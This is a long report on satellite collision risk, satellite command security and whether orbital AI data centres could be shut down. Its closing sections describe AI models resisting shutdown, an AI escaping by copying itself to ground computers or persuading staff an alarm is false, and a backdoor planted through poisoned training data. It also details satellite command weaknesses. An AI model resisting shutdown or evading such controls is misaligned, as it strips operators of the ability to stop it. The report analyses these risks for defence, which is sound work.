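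If the whole fleet fails at once, most of its satellites are near others that cannot manoeuvre either. The risk then depends on how quickly the operator can restore control. The table uses the May 2026 value of 2.5 days for all of low Earth orbit. The last column scales this to 10.5 days in proportion to the June 2025 result for the smaller distance.

| Time without manoeuvres | Chance of a pass within the larger distance | Chance with the smaller distance |
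|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 18% | 5% |
| 1 day | 33% | 9% |
| 3 days | 70% | 25% |
| 7 days | 94% | 49% |

These figures are too high for a failure of Starlink alone, because other operators could still move their satellites away from Starlinks. Those operators could not prevent collisions between two Starlinks, or between a Starlink and debris.

A faulty update could cause such a failure if it stopped the thrusters or attitude control on every satellite that installed it. It could also make the satellites move the wrong way, which might be worse than not moving, and the clock does not cover that case. Sending the update to a few satellites first reduces the risk more than proportionally. If the fault disables a tenth of the fleet instead of all of it, there are only about a hundredth as many pairs in which neither satellite can move.

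Losing the command network would be less dangerous at first. The satellites would still have working thrusters and the latest conjunction messages, and could keep to their places in the constellation. But the messages would go out of date, and the satellites could no longer share their planned paths. Predictions for debris would stay useful for longer than those for other satellites, which might manoeuvre at any time.

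A solar storm can disrupt many fleets at once without damaging any satellite. During the storm of May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low Earth orbit manoeuvred within three days to make up for the extra drag, according to Thiele and colleagues. Position errors in such conditions can reach several kilometres, so operators may not know which way to move even working satellites.

### Would more onboard autonomy help?

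People who favour more autonomy point to the time ground control takes. "You can't have humans in the loop," Howard Cannon of the Starling project told SpaceNews. A satellite that can find other objects and plan its own manoeuvres could also keep avoiding collisions while its ground stations are not working. In a later test, Starling combined tracking by its star cameras with onboard manoeuvre planning. The project's manager told NASA that with this combination a swarm could detect nearby objects and plan to avoid them on its own.

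One argument against automatic collision avoidance is that thousands of satellites with the same software can all make the same mistake, and the more that software is allowed to do, the more harm the mistake can cause. An operator can stop a bad batch of commands halfway through, but a bug that is already on every satellite may appear on all of them on the same day. DART's collision avoidance failed because it used the same wrong estimates as its guidance, and a fleet that takes all its data from one source could repeat that error on thousands of satellites.

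Newman and Hejduk consider full autonomy incompatible with safe operation, even if the software has no bugs. They argue that a satellite that plans alone has no information about other satellites' planned manoeuvres, and cameras can show a manoeuvre only once it has begun. Oktenli adds that one fleet's manoeuvres can make another fleet's predictions wrong and set off further manoeuvres.

Onboard autonomy therefore probably lowers the risk from a short loss of contact and raises the risk from a software fault. Nobody has published figures for how often either would disable a large fleet, so weighing the two risks is a matter of judgement. Oktenli proposes a rule that would keep some of the benefit: a satellite's freedom to act should shrink as its data get worse. A Starlink that had been out of contact with the ground for a day might still dodge debris with a well-known orbit, but would otherwise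 keep to its last published path so that other satellites could avoid it. Every satellite would need extra software to apply the rule, and SpaceX would have to test it separately from the planner it restricts.

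## When someone else can command the satellite

An outsider who can command a satellite can order manoeuvres that its collision avoidance software is meant to prevent. Anyone with a suitable antenna can transmit to a satellite, so the satellite has to verify the sender from the message itself. Researchers have found some satellites that made no such check and others whose checks were weak. But the attacks recorded for 2025 all hit systems on the ground.

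### How a satellite recognises its operator

Before launch, the operator usually stores a secret key on the satellite and keeps a copy on the ground. For each telecommand, ground software uses the key to calculate a short number, the authentication tag:

tag = MAC(K, counter, command)

where K is the key and MAC (message authentication code) is a function whose result nobody can predict without K. The satellite repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the tags differ. An outsider who changes "camera on" to "camera off" cannot produce a matching tag.

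The counter goes up with each command. The satellite stores the last number it accepted and rejects any command whose number is not higher. Without this check, an outsider could record a genuine command to fire a thruster and send it again a week later, and the tag would still match.

Encryption hides a command's content but does not prove who sent it. With some common methods, flipping one bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the command, so an outsider could alter a command without being able to read it.

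Someone without the key can still guess the tag, so it has to be long enough to make guessing impractical. A 32-bit tag has about 4.3 billion possible values. In *SatBleed*, Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues (2026) examined satellite radio modules from three suppliers and found tags of this length in two of them. They estimate that trying every value would take under 10 hours at 50 Mbit/s. That would take up to 80 of the longest passes over one station. At 9.6 kbit/s, it would take about six years of continuous contact. Adding four bytes to the tag would multiply these times by 4.3 billion. A satellite could instead stop listening after many wrong tags, but then anyone could shut out the operator by sending them deliberately.

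How operators manage keys depends on the mission. In Thummala and colleagues' examples, a short-lived CubeSat keeps one key for its whole life, while a navigation satellite built to last 15 years has dedicated security hardware, backups and regular key changes. Some satellites instead use digital signatures and hold only a public key, which can check a signature but not create one, so copying it doesn't let a thief forge commands. Signatures are longer than tags and take more computing. If special circuits do this work, the satellite may have to use the same method until it retires, even if someone learns to break it.

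To change a key, the operator can send a new one encrypted with a master key used only for that purpose. If the satellite stores the new key wrongly, it will reject later commands, so it should keep the old key until a command using the new one has succeeded. CryptoLib is NASA's open-source library for protecting radio links with spacecraft. According to GCVE (2025), a public register of software flaws, versions before 1.3.2 did not check whether a key change by radio had worked, which could have let someone hijack a spacecraft. According to another GCVE entry, the same versions could also use a set of security settings without checking that it was active.

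### When the check shuts out the operator

A flipped bit in the key can make a satellite reject its own operator. A flipped bit in the counter can do the same, or make the satellite accept old commands again. Suppose the last number the satellite accepted was 5,120. If a particle flips the bit worth 4,096, the stored number drops to 1,024, and recorded commands numbered 1,025 to 5,120 become valid again. If it flips the bit worth 1,048,576, the stored number jumps to 1,053,696, and the satellite rejects the operator's next million commands. The operator could skip ahead to a higher number, but would first have to work out what had happened, so the satellite should report its counter in telemetry.

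Designers often provide a way around the check for such cases. Planta and colleagues report that satellites routinely have diagnostic back doors and "clear modes", in which they accept unprotected commands. A clear mode that starts after a week without a valid command could save a satellite with a damaged key. But it would also let anyone who knew about it command the satellite, and an attacker could trigger it by jamming the operator's signals for a week. Thummala and colleagues therefore want a satellite to return to a known-good security state after a reset, never to one without authentication.

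A compromise is to keep an emergency path that can do very little. ESTCube-1, Estonia's first satellite, had a separate antenna for receiving an emergency reset signal. A safer version would require its own key, held in memory that the flight software cannot change, and would accept only a few commands, such as restarting the computer, restoring the original keys and turning on the transmitter. It would reject thruster commands and new software. An outsider who gained access could then interrupt the mission but not steer the satellite.

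### Flaws in the satellites themselves

In 2023 academic researchers reported 13 flaws in a security analysis of the onboard software of three satellites. They had negotiated at length to obtain the software.

| Satellite | Protection for commands | Link between payload and bus |
|---|---|---|
| ESTCube-1 (University of Tartu's CubeSat, retired in 2015) | None | The flight computer controlled the payload directly |
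| OPS-SAT (ESA) | One radio link had protection; on the other, the developers had switched it off | The payload could send commands to the bus, even to replace its software |
| Flying Laptop (University of Stuttgart) | Encryption without authentication | The researchers found none |

The researchers ran their own code on a rebuilt ESTCube-1 computer and an emulated OPS-SAT computer, but only analysed the code for Flying Laptop. They did not attack any satellite in orbit. The OPS-SAT result matters most for onboard AI because the trusted computer, which was meant to stop experiments that went wrong, obeyed commands from the computer that ran them.

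The researchers also surveyed satellite developers, who reported command protection on 9 of 17 satellites and none on 3, and gave no clear answer for 5. For 5 of the 9, however, the developers counted the secrecy of the radio protocol as protection. One developer told the researchers, "We focused on providing a functioning system instead of a secure one." The survey figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that most small satellites outside constellations have no command protection.

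A flaw in a mass-produced part can affect many missions at once. The worst flaw that Planta and colleagues found was in a GomSpace radio module used in both satellites and ground stations. An attacker posing as the satellite could make the ground station reveal the key used to authenticate telecommands. The researchers confirmed the flaw on the equipment, then studied public recordings of signals from 64 active missions and judged 28 of those missions likely to be vulnerable.

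They call 28 a lower bound because they left out missions with encrypted telemetry, which they could not classify. But the estimate could also be too high, because it assumes that operators use the supplier's own ground equipment, with software from April 2025. An outsider with a stolen key would still need a directional antenna, good timing and a transmitter that the authorities might trace. GomSpace plans to fix some current models as well as the next generation. Updating modules in orbit is riskier, since a bad patch could cut off the radio link needed to correct it.

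#### The OPS-SAT exercise

In 2023 ESA invited outsiders to try to take over its satellite OPS-SAT. A team of four from the French company Thales used the ordinary access ESA gave experimenters to upload software that looked harmless but contained a weakness. They later used that weakness to reach a restricted part of the satellite's software. They replaced a photograph and turned the satellite away from its normal direction. According to Thales, they could also hide chosen areas in pictures and conceal what they were doing from ESA.

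Thales announced that it had seized control of the satellite, but ESA knew the plan in advance and kept its own access throughout. The Thales team had inside information and had rehearsed on a copy on the ground. The malicious code stayed in working memory, so a reset removed it, and ESA says the method no longer works. ESA also says that none of its other satellites let outsiders run software on board. Companies that rent out computers in orbit do, because running customers' software is their business.

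### Attacks and flaws on the ground

The best-known attack on a satellite service targeted equipment on the ground. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an intruder used a badly configured remote-access device to enter the ground network that managed KA-SAT, a geostationary internet satellite. The intruder then sent customers' modems genuine management commands that overwrote data in their memory, knocking tens of thousands of modems offline. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports no evidence that the satellite was affected. About 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe lost remote monitoring, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Why Space Infrastructure's Biggest Cyber Risk Never Leaves the Ground*. US officials blamed the Russian military, according to a press report cited in CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

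Authentication cannot stop an intruder who gets into the system that authenticates commands, so an unsecured mission control console could be as dangerous as a stolen key. *CVE-2026-60112* (INCIBE, 2026) describes a flaw in AIT, an open-source console from NASA and JPL, that let anyone who could reach the console over a network send spacecraft commands without logging in. Keeping outsiders off the network would not have been enough, because AIT also lacked protection against requests that other websites make through an operator's browser (Paganini, 2026, *Critical Flaw in NASA/JPL Open-Source Spacecraft Command Software Allowed Unauthenticated Command Execution*).

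In *Burning Trashing Spacecraft Crashing*, Olchawa and Starcik (2025) listed seven flaws, four of them critical, in OpenC3 COSMOS, a control program like AIT. They also showed that a rogue ground station could exploit flaws in cFS, NASA's widely used flight software, to run its own code. Red Hot Cyber notes that they staged one of their attacks on control software in a simulator.

Headlines can exaggerate such findings. In September 2025 an AI tool from the company AISLE found a three-year-old flaw in CryptoLib, and NASA's developers released a fix within days. The flaw was serious, but it was in ground-system code for logging in to a key management service, and AISLE's *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)* states that an attacker would already have needed access to the computer running that code. The flaw alone would not have let an outsider take over a spacecraft, yet the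 news article *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew* relays a warning that hackers could have taken over countless missions.

### Is the ground the weaker point?

An ETH Zurich study quoted by IT Brew counted 407 cyber operations against the space sector in 2025. The operations hit at least 183 organisations, and every operation targeted ground equipment or office computers. Poirier, who wrote the study, found them by searching Telegram channels, criminals' forums and other open sources (Poirier, 2026, *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*).

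This method finds attacks that somebody has announced or noticed. It would probably miss a quiet intrusion into a satellite, because the operator might mistake it for a fault. Infosecurity Magazine reports that operators often record incidents as anomalies and that governments classify incidents on military systems. The count is therefore good evidence that ground systems are attacked far more often than satellites, but it does little to show that nobody attacks satellites.

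Whether the satellite or its operator's network is easier to break into depends on how the satellite checks commands. If it checks them properly, an intruder will usually do better to go through the network. If it checks nothing, as on ESTCube-1, the network's security hardly matters, because an outsider can command the satellite directly. An operator can replace a compromised control-room computer within days, but a flaw in a satellite's radio may remain until the satellite burns up. Most operators should probably secure the ground first, because it is attacked more and they can still change it after launch, but they have to secure the satellite before it launches.

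### What onboard AI adds

A satellite with AI carries model files as well as programs, and someone could tamper with either. The operator's signature protects a model from tampering on its way to the satellite, but not before it is signed. An insider could alter the training data so that a ship detector learns to ignore any ship with a certain pattern on its deck. Tests that did not include the pattern would not reveal the sabotage. Operators therefore need to control who can change the training data, including data used for learning in orbit. False labels for Edge Node Lite's Moon network, for example, would have changed what it learned without any change to its code.

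An attacker can also gain access to a satellite through its suppliers. *SpyChain* (2025) describes how small satellites combine onboard AI with parts from many outside companies. In a NASA simulator, researchers showed that a supplier's malicious component could pass integration and send false telemetry that the ground software accepted.

An outsider without access to the radio may also influence the software through its sensors. Decoys on the ground could draw an automatic targeting system away from what it should photograph. False readings from inside the satellite can cause its fault protection to harm it. In an example from Thummala and colleagues, a false voltage reading makes a battery look full, so the satellite stops charging it and the battery runs flat. Command authentication does not help, because the satellite's own software gives the harmful order.

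A model that interprets messages can create a new way to send a satellite commands. On 27 July 2026, radio amateurs in Norway spoke to OPS-SAT PRETTY, an experimental ESA satellite, and asked it to run the video game Doom. According to Myle, in *Someone Told a Satellite to Play Doom. It Obeyed*, a speech-recognition model on board picked out enough of a set phrase for the satellite to start the game. The test was harmless, but Myle notes that authentication and protection against replayed messages would need rigorous checks before real use. A model can work out what a message means, but recognising a phrase does not prove who spoke it, so ordinary cryptographic code should decide whether the sender may give that order.

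Customers who share a payload computer also need protection from each other. Software containers use few resources, but all the containers on a computer share one operating system, and a flaw in it can let a program escape its container. Virtual machines separate customers more strongly but use more memory. Giving each customer a separate computer is safer still, but it adds weight and helps less if the computers share wiring. Planta and colleagues found that an Endurosat radio module accepted unsigned software from other devices on the satellite's internal network. Endurosat also builds satellites that carry several customers' payloads, so one customer's compromised device might be able to take over a radio that all of them depend on.

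An attack could spread from one satellite to others over the links between them. Planta and colleagues describe malicious software that would copy itself this way, though they did not demonstrate it. If every infected satellite infected one more on each 95-minute orbit, a single infection could reach 1,000 satellites in about 16 hours. Each satellite should therefore check the operator's signature itself, even when an update comes from another satellite in the fleet. This would not stop an intruder who had the signing key or could bypass the check.

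### Taking a satellite back

Viasat could repair its modems with a factory reset, and it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. Thummala and colleagues point out that investigators had to collect modems from several countries and connect to them directly to find out what had happened. Nobody can repair or replace a satellite in orbit this way, or collect it for direct examination.

An intruder can also make recovery harder:

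- If the intruder changes the keys, the satellite treats its owner as the outsider.
- If the intruder turns off the receiver, the owner must wait for a timer or a separate circuit to turn it back on.
- If the intruder fires the thrusters, the propellant is gone for good. A satellite that needs 10 metres per second a year to hold its height would lose five years of station-keeping in a burn of 50 metres per second.
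- If the intruder falsifies the telemetry, the operator may not notice any of this.

An operator who notices the intrusion may still respond too late. With one ground station, a response takes about three hours, and the satellite may come within range of the intruder's station first.

The usual recovery tools are meant for accidents and may fail against an attacker. Restarting OPS-SAT removed the intruders' code because the code was only in working memory. An intruder who could write to storage might also replace the known-good software image. Planta and colleagues warn that malicious software could also hide in a backup computer that is normally off, so switching to that computer would reactivate it. None of the radio modules they examined had a fallback that could withstand such an attack.

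Signed software is the first defence. The satellite should check the signature every time a device starts, so that it refuses altered code even if someone has stored it on board. Only one of the three radio modules did this. In 2026 the space security conference CYSAT reported that the firmware check in a CubeSpace reaction wheel was not a real signature. A simple checksum can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who alters a file can calculate a new checksum to match. The engineering body IEEE approved a design standard for secure satellites in 2026, though it will do little for those already in orbit.

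The bus should also limit which commands it accepts from the payload. It could accept a few, such as a turn within set angles, and reject the rest. OPS-SAT's bus could not do this because it did not distinguish the payload's commands from those sent from the ground. Planta and colleagues suggest that, for the most dangerous actions, the device that carries out a command should check it. A thruster controller could require a signed, single-use order that expires after a set time, so that a compromised flight computer could not forge one.

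To recover from an intrusion that gets past these barriers, the satellite needs a small supervisory computer, separate from its main one. The supervisor would have its own receiver, its own key and software that nobody can rewrite in orbit. It could cut power to the other computers, then restore their original software and keys. Anyone who stole the supervisor's key could override the whole satellite, so the operator should keep that key offline and use it only for recovery.

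A supervisor cannot recover propellant once it has been used, so the thruster controller could enforce a daily limit on velocity change that the flight computer cannot raise. With a limit of 1 metre per second a day, an intruder would need more than three months to waste a supply of 100 metres per second. Ordinary avoidance manoeuvres could still go ahead, because they need only centimetres per second. A satellite still climbing to its working orbit would need a higher limit, and someone would have to lower it on arrival.

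## Whether AI data centres in orbit could be shut down

A supervisory computer that can cut power to the rest of a satellite would stop both an unwanted AI model and an intruder. This matters most for orbital data centres, which are satellites or groups of satellites that mainly run computing work for users elsewhere. The operators of the AI test satellites flying in December 2026 can probably stop them with a command, but anyone else would find it much harder. For the large fleets that companies have proposed, whether they could be shut down depends mostly on what the designers install before launch.

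### What is in orbit and what is on paper

Only a few satellites have run large AI models or carried data-centre chips. Forethought lists Starcloud-1, a 60 kg test satellite that the startup Starcloud launched in 2025 with one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. It also lists China's Three-Body Computing Constellation, whose 12 working satellites have run Alibaba's language model Qwen3.

Google followed on 1 October 2026 with a test satellite for Project Suncatcher, its research programme on computing in orbit. *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026) names the satellite company Planet as Google's partner. The satellite carries four TPUs, Google's AI chips, and its solar panels supply about 1 kW, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. The satellite can run only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's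 *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026).

In late October, Google's Project Suncatcher team sent a prompt to its prototype satellite during a pass over a ground station, and the language model Gemma 4 wrote a haiku in response. The satellite sent the reply down as it flew over Svalbard, according to Mediasat's *Google gets its first AI response from orbit* (2026). Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, calls it the first AI response from a data-centre TPU in orbit. Google plans to launch two linked satellites in 2027.

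SpaceX's Starmind is far larger, but none of it is in orbit. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved up to one million satellites at altitudes from 500 to about 1,002 km, according to Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026). SpaceX had asked in January for orbits as high as 2,000 km, according to an FCC notice (2026).

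Each satellite could use about 250 kW and have the computing capacity of a full rack of AI servers, according to ETN's *Muskin hullussa visiossa AI-datakeskukset kommunikoivat 10 terabitin laserlinkeillä*. Groups of about ten satellites would be linked by lasers at some 10 terabits per second. A million such satellites would use 250 GW, while Forethought cites forecasts of perhaps 100 GW of new data centres on the ground by 2030.

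Lasers would also carry Starmind's routine commands, partly through the existing Starlink network. SpaceX (2026) told the FCC in March that the system would rely almost entirely on these links and keep radio as a limited backup. The approval allows SpaceX to command the satellites by Ka-band radio only if the lasers fail.

Elon Musk expects the first launches by the end of June 2027, according to La Voce di Venezia's *Starmind*, while ETN reports the third quarter. Starcloud plans 88,000 satellites, and Blue Origin has also proposed a constellation. A company with an approved filing may still be unable to build its fleet, and many details of the shutdown arrangements could still change.

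### Seven ways to stop the computing

Someone could shut down an orbital data centre by ending a single job, turning off the computers or removing the satellite. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Method | Who could do it | How fast | What it depends on | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's command | The operator, or a government that can compel it | Seconds by laser; minutes to hours by radio | A working receiver, valid keys and a computer that obeys | Almost none |
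| Removing the workload | The operator, sometimes the customer | Seconds to minutes | Payload software that obeys, and a record of every copy | Lost work |
| Cutting off ground gateways | The operator or the countries that host them | Minutes to days | Closing every route to the ground | Lost service; computing may continue |
| Cutting power or turning the panels away | The operator or an onboard guard | Seconds with a switch; minutes or longer with pointing | Switches or attitude control that the AI cannot override | Little with a switch; pointing may cost the satellite |
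| Deorbiting | The operator | Weeks to months | Thrusters, attitude control and commands | Loss of the satellite |
| Another spacecraft | A few governments and companies | Days to months | A suitable craft in a nearby orbit | Possible collision or broken parts |
| Destruction | Countries with anti-satellite weapons | Minutes to hours once ready | Good tracking and a decision to attack | Debris and possible conflict |

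#### Commands and workloads

A command from the operator is the best way to shut down a satellite, when it works. Starmind's lasers could carry the command to a satellite on the far side of the Earth within seconds, without waiting for the satellite to pass over a ground station. But if the satellite were tumbling, the operator could reach it only by radio.

Shutting down a whole fleet by radio would be slow. Suppose SpaceX had 100 antennas free, and each needed a minute to find a satellite, send it a signed command and confirm the result. Turning off 100,000 satellites would take about 17 hours, and turning off a million would take about a week. SpaceX could speed this up by sending one command to all the satellites in an antenna's beam at once, but it would still have to check which ones had turned off.

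An operator can remove the workload by cancelling the job and deleting the model's weights, which leaves the satellite running for other customers. Forethought suggests launching satellites without any model and sending the weights up later over an encrypted link. The operator could also store the weights encrypted and keep the key only in the satellite's working memory. Cutting the power would then erase the key, and the stored model would be unusable until the operator sent the key again.

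This works only if the operator knows where all the copies are. A one-terabyte model would take 80 seconds to cross a 100 Gbit/s laser link, which is about the fastest speed Forethought gives for today's commercial links between satellites. At the speed planned within a Starmind group, it would take less than a second. The operator would therefore have to stop the whole group at once, and any copy on the ground would still survive.

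#### Ground gateways

Gateways are the antenna sites where satellite traffic joins the internet. A government can order the closure of a gateway on its territory, or cut off the site's electricity, without access to the satellite. This stops customers from using the satellite through that site, but the chips can keep running because they are powered by sunlight. A satellite that answers customers' questions would soon be idle, while one working on a long task could continue and store the results.

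Because Starmind would send traffic through Starlink, closing every gateway would also cut off Starlink's internet customers. It would cut the operator's normal command path too, so the operator should turn off the computers before closing the gateways.

Outsiders could use the same method by jamming the satellites' signals. Forethought reports that Iranian jamming in 2026 caused Starlink terminals to lose more than 80 per cent of their data packets, and that SpaceX reduced the loss to about 10 per cent in some areas. A jammer affects only the places within its range, and the fleet could send its traffic down elsewhere. Jamming could also block a radio command to shut down.

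#### Power, pointing and cooling

The bus can stop the computing by opening a switch between the solar panels and the AI computers. If the bus keeps its own power supply, the satellite can still communicate with the ground, avoid collisions and restart the AI computers later. An onboard guard could use the same switch.

Turning the panels edge-on to the Sun is slower and riskier, because a 100 kWh battery would keep a 250 kW payload running for 24 minutes, and then the bus might lose power too. Disabling attitude control may not be enough, because a tumbling Starmind satellite with one-sided panels would still collect more than 60 kW on average in sunlight.

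The operator could also stop the coolant pumps so that the chips overheat. According to Forethought, AI chips typically slow down automatically at around 83 to 85 °C. If two tonnes of hardware with the same specific heat as aluminium absorbed 250 kW of heat, it would warm by 45 °C in about five and a half minutes. Stopping the pumps might damage the chips, so it makes sense only if the power switch has failed.

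#### Bringing the satellite down

Deorbiting is permanent but slow. An electric thruster that changes a satellite's speed by 0.1 mm per second every second would take about 16 days to lower it from 550 km to 300 km, where drag would soon bring it down. From 1,000 km, it would take about six weeks. The computers could keep running for most of that time, so the operator should switch them off first.

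Altitude matters more if the thrusters do not work, because drag takes centuries to bring down most satellites from the upper part of Starmind's range. The FCC has so far accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026).

#### Force from outside

A visiting spacecraft might turn a satellite's panels away from the Sun, block its laser terminals or damage its electronics. Shading the panels would be difficult because the visitor would need a screen of similar size. By Forethought's figures, a Starlink-type array needs about 1,300 square metres of panels to produce 250 kW. China, Russia and the United States are all developing spacecraft that can closely approach others. Forethought also cites a US intelligence assessment that China is pursuing microwave weapons, which could disable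 electronics without creating debris.

These methods work better against a single satellite than against a fleet. Approaching each satellite takes propellant and time, while the fleet's owner can launch replacements in batches. Forethought therefore thinks the owner of a large constellation would have the advantage, unless the attacker invested heavily.

Missiles are faster, and China, India, Russia and the United States have each destroyed one of their own satellites in tests. Forethought puts the cost of an anti-satellite weapon at tens of millions of dollars, compared with a few million for a satellite. At $20 million each, missiles for just 1,000 satellites would cost $20 billion. Starmind satellites would probably cost more than today's Starlinks, which would narrow the cost gap. Debris from the strikes would also threaten everyone's satellites. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable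 many more satellites at once, including those of the country that set it off.

### The argument that nobody could turn it off

A government can stop a data centre on the ground without the owner's help by sending in police, ordering the power company to disconnect the building or seizing the machines. Critics of orbital data centres worry that governments lose these options once a data centre is launched.

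*Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a JURIST commentary by Vishal Sharma, a specialist in data privacy law, argues that states could not easily shut down, sanction or inspect AI in orbit, because no regulator can board a satellite. Sharma proposes building monitors into the hardware that continuously prove it is following the rules. But Sharma accepts that the United States would keep jurisdiction over SpaceX's satellites. The warning is therefore much stronger for India or the European Union, whose citizens' data might be on board, than for the United States.

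Leicht (2026) accepts that American law would still apply to American companies, but asks what a government could do in practice if a company ignored it. In one scenario, an AI company that believes it is close to building superintelligence stops obeying the government. In another, the AI stops obeying everyone. In either case, Leicht thinks the government could only shoot down the satellites or hope that the company still cares about court orders.

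Leicht also doubts that gateways would give a government lasting control, because the owner could use a backup site or build another. Staff might also be a weaker means of control if AI agents did most of a company's research. Local protest would lose much of its force, because power over AI infrastructure would move from many towns and states to launch sites and a few national agencies.

Governments could stop almost any company that exists today from using an orbital data centre to do business with people on Earth without resorting to a military strike, although some people claim that only a strike would work. The company's managers, engineers and customers live on Earth. A government can fine the company, freeze its accounts, arrest its managers, block its launches, close gateways or forbid customers to pay. A company that wants to stay in business has every reason to send the shutdown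 command before things go that far.

Leicht's two options also leave out seizing the control room. Police can enter the building where the operator commands the satellite and take charge of the keys. For the government of the country where the operator works, this is a fairly close substitute for entering a data centre, although police would need staff who could operate the system, and backup control sites could be in other countries. A foreign government would not have this option.

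The satellites are also fragile. Nobody can hide them, put them in a bunker or send technicians to repair them. Forethought assumes a working life of about five years and expects chip failures to remove about 38 per cent of a fleet's computing capacity in that time. Ordinary silicon solar panels would lose about a third of their output. If the owner could no longer launch replacements, the fleet would gradually become weaker and out of date.

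Control over launches can limit how large a fleet becomes, but it is little help in an emergency because it cannot stop a fleet that is already running. The satellites' five-year life is mainly a business estimate, based on how quickly better chips appear, and they would not stop working then. On Forethought's assumptions, more than 60 per cent of the chips would still work after five years.

The claim that data centres in orbit could escape shutdown is therefore weakest when a government can compel the operator to act and has time to do so. It is stronger if the operator can no longer command its satellites, if the danger develops within hours, or if the country that wants a shutdown has no power over the operator.

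### Why theft is harder and destruction easier

Forethought concludes that AI models in orbit would be harder for outsiders to steal, but the hardware would be easier for them to destroy. On the ground, a thief might bribe a technician, plug in a storage device or tamper with a server during maintenance. None of this is possible once a satellite is in orbit. Designers can also leave out docking ports and external data connections so that a visiting spacecraft cannot connect to the satellite.

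Keeping a model in orbit gives some protection against theft, but a thief could still attack the control network, the uplink stations or the factory, and an insider could copy the model before launch. Forethought reached its conclusion by comparing routes of attack and did not test a satellite. The conclusion would hold best if the weights never had to return to Earth and no copy remained on an ordinary server. Few companies would accept those conditions for a model worth billions.

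A data centre in orbit is easier to destroy than one on the ground because a satellite has thin walls, follows a predictable path and has nothing around it for protection. An attack would also kill nobody directly, so a government might be more willing to order one than to bomb a building with people inside.

Protection against theft can also make a legitimate shutdown harder. If a satellite has strong encryption, no outside connections and keys held by a single owner, a regulator who wants to stop it is locked out along with the spies. A government that wants its own shutdown switch therefore has to ask for it before launch, and the switch gives thieves and saboteurs another target.

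### When the AI resists its operator

All of this assumes that the AI does nothing to prevent a shutdown, but in some laboratory tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to turn them off. A tendency to resist would not be enough to keep a satellite running, because the operator can act on several parts of the satellite without the model's cooperation.

| What the AI would have to control | What could prevent it | What current and planned designs offer |
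|---|---|---|
| The command path | Hardware-decoded commands, and keys outside the AI computer | Suncatcher's team reaches it during ground passes; Starmind would use lasers, with radio as a backup |
| Power | A switch that only the bus can operate | Suncatcher can run a TPU for only about 20 minutes at a time; reports on Starmind do not describe its switches |
| Pointing and thrusters | A bus that limits or refuses the payload's requests | InnoCube's network drove the wheels, but only for short periods and within a Safety Cage |
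| Links to other computers | Gateways and neighbouring satellites that can refuse its traffic | Suncatcher has no partner satellite yet; Starmind would have fast links to many |
| Fault protection | Timers and battery limits on separate circuits | Edge Node Lite had a separate microcontroller; OPS-SAT's trusted computer obeyed commands from the payload |

An AI would need nearly all of these at once to keep running for long against its operator's wishes. If it could ignore commands but not control the power switch, the operator could cut its power. If it controlled the switch but not the timers, it might lose power when a timer ran out. It could do without links to other computers if one satellite could run the whole model, but then it would be confined to that satellite.

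No satellite flying today is known to give a language model all this control. In Google's tests, Gemma 4 wrote poems and reported on the payload's technical status. Reading telemetry is different from commanding the satellite bus, but a later team might find it convenient to let the model do both.

Multiple barriers are valuable only if they are independent. If an AI had a one in ten chance of getting past each of five independent barriers, its chance of getting past all five would be one in 100,000. If a single flight computer ran all five, an AI that took over that computer would get past them all at once, and its chance could be close to one in ten. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a switch with its own circuit adds more protection than another rule in the same software.

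An AI might also avoid the barriers in ways that better satellite hardware would not prevent. It could copy itself to a computer on the ground before the shutdown, or persuade an employee that the alarm was false. Managers might also hesitate to turn it off because customers depend on the services it runs.

#### A switch that works when nobody can send a command

Leicht argues that governments should require a remote kill switch before companies launch enough computing power to be dangerous. The most cautious version is a dead man's switch, which turns the computers off unless someone regularly approves their continued use. It could work as follows:

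1. A separate circuit on the bus controls the power supply to the AI computers and has its own clock.
2. Every day, people on the ground sign a short permit with a key that no AI system can use. The permit contains a date and a number, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
3. The satellite receives the permit by laser or radio, and the circuit checks the signature.
4. A valid permit restarts a 24-hour countdown. If the countdown ends, the circuit cuts power to the AI computers and leaves the rest of the satellite running.
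5. The computers stay off until a new permit arrives.

Intelsat gave Galaxy 15 a similar rule, with a 21-day limit, after its recovery. For an orbital data centre, the rule would make controls on the ground much more effective, because closing the gateways and withholding permits would stop the computing within a day, without firing a missile or creating debris.

The switch would also create new risks. An enemy that jammed the permits could turn off the fleet, and so could a fire at the control centre. A longer countdown would reduce these risks but leave a dangerous system running for longer. Whoever held the key would have great power over everyone who used the fleet, which is why Leicht wants the rules for using the key settled in advance. Splitting the key among several people or institutions would limit that power, though any of them might then be able to block a permit.

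SpaceX could not add the circuit to a satellite already in orbit. It could upload software that does the same job, but an AI that controlled the flight computer might be able to disable that software. The decision to include the circuit therefore has to come before mass production, which ETN expects in 2028 and 2029.

Leicht wants countries to be able to destroy dangerous data centres in orbit if diplomacy and switches both fail, and cautiously defends building more anti-satellite weapons as a deterrent. But these weapons would also threaten ordinary satellites, and a country might use them after misunderstanding what a rival's satellites were doing. Using a dead man's switch would do far less damage, though a rival country would have to trust that it worked.

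### One satellite, a fleet, and a fleet that AI controls

A single test satellite would be the easiest to shut down. Suncatcher has about 1 kW of power, less than many electric kettles use. If its operators lost control of the AI computer, it could not run continuously for long, and there is no second satellite it could copy itself to. The operators might have to wait for the satellite to pass over a ground station, but the computer could do little harm in the meantime. At worst, they would probably have to switch off the payload permanently and lose an experiment.

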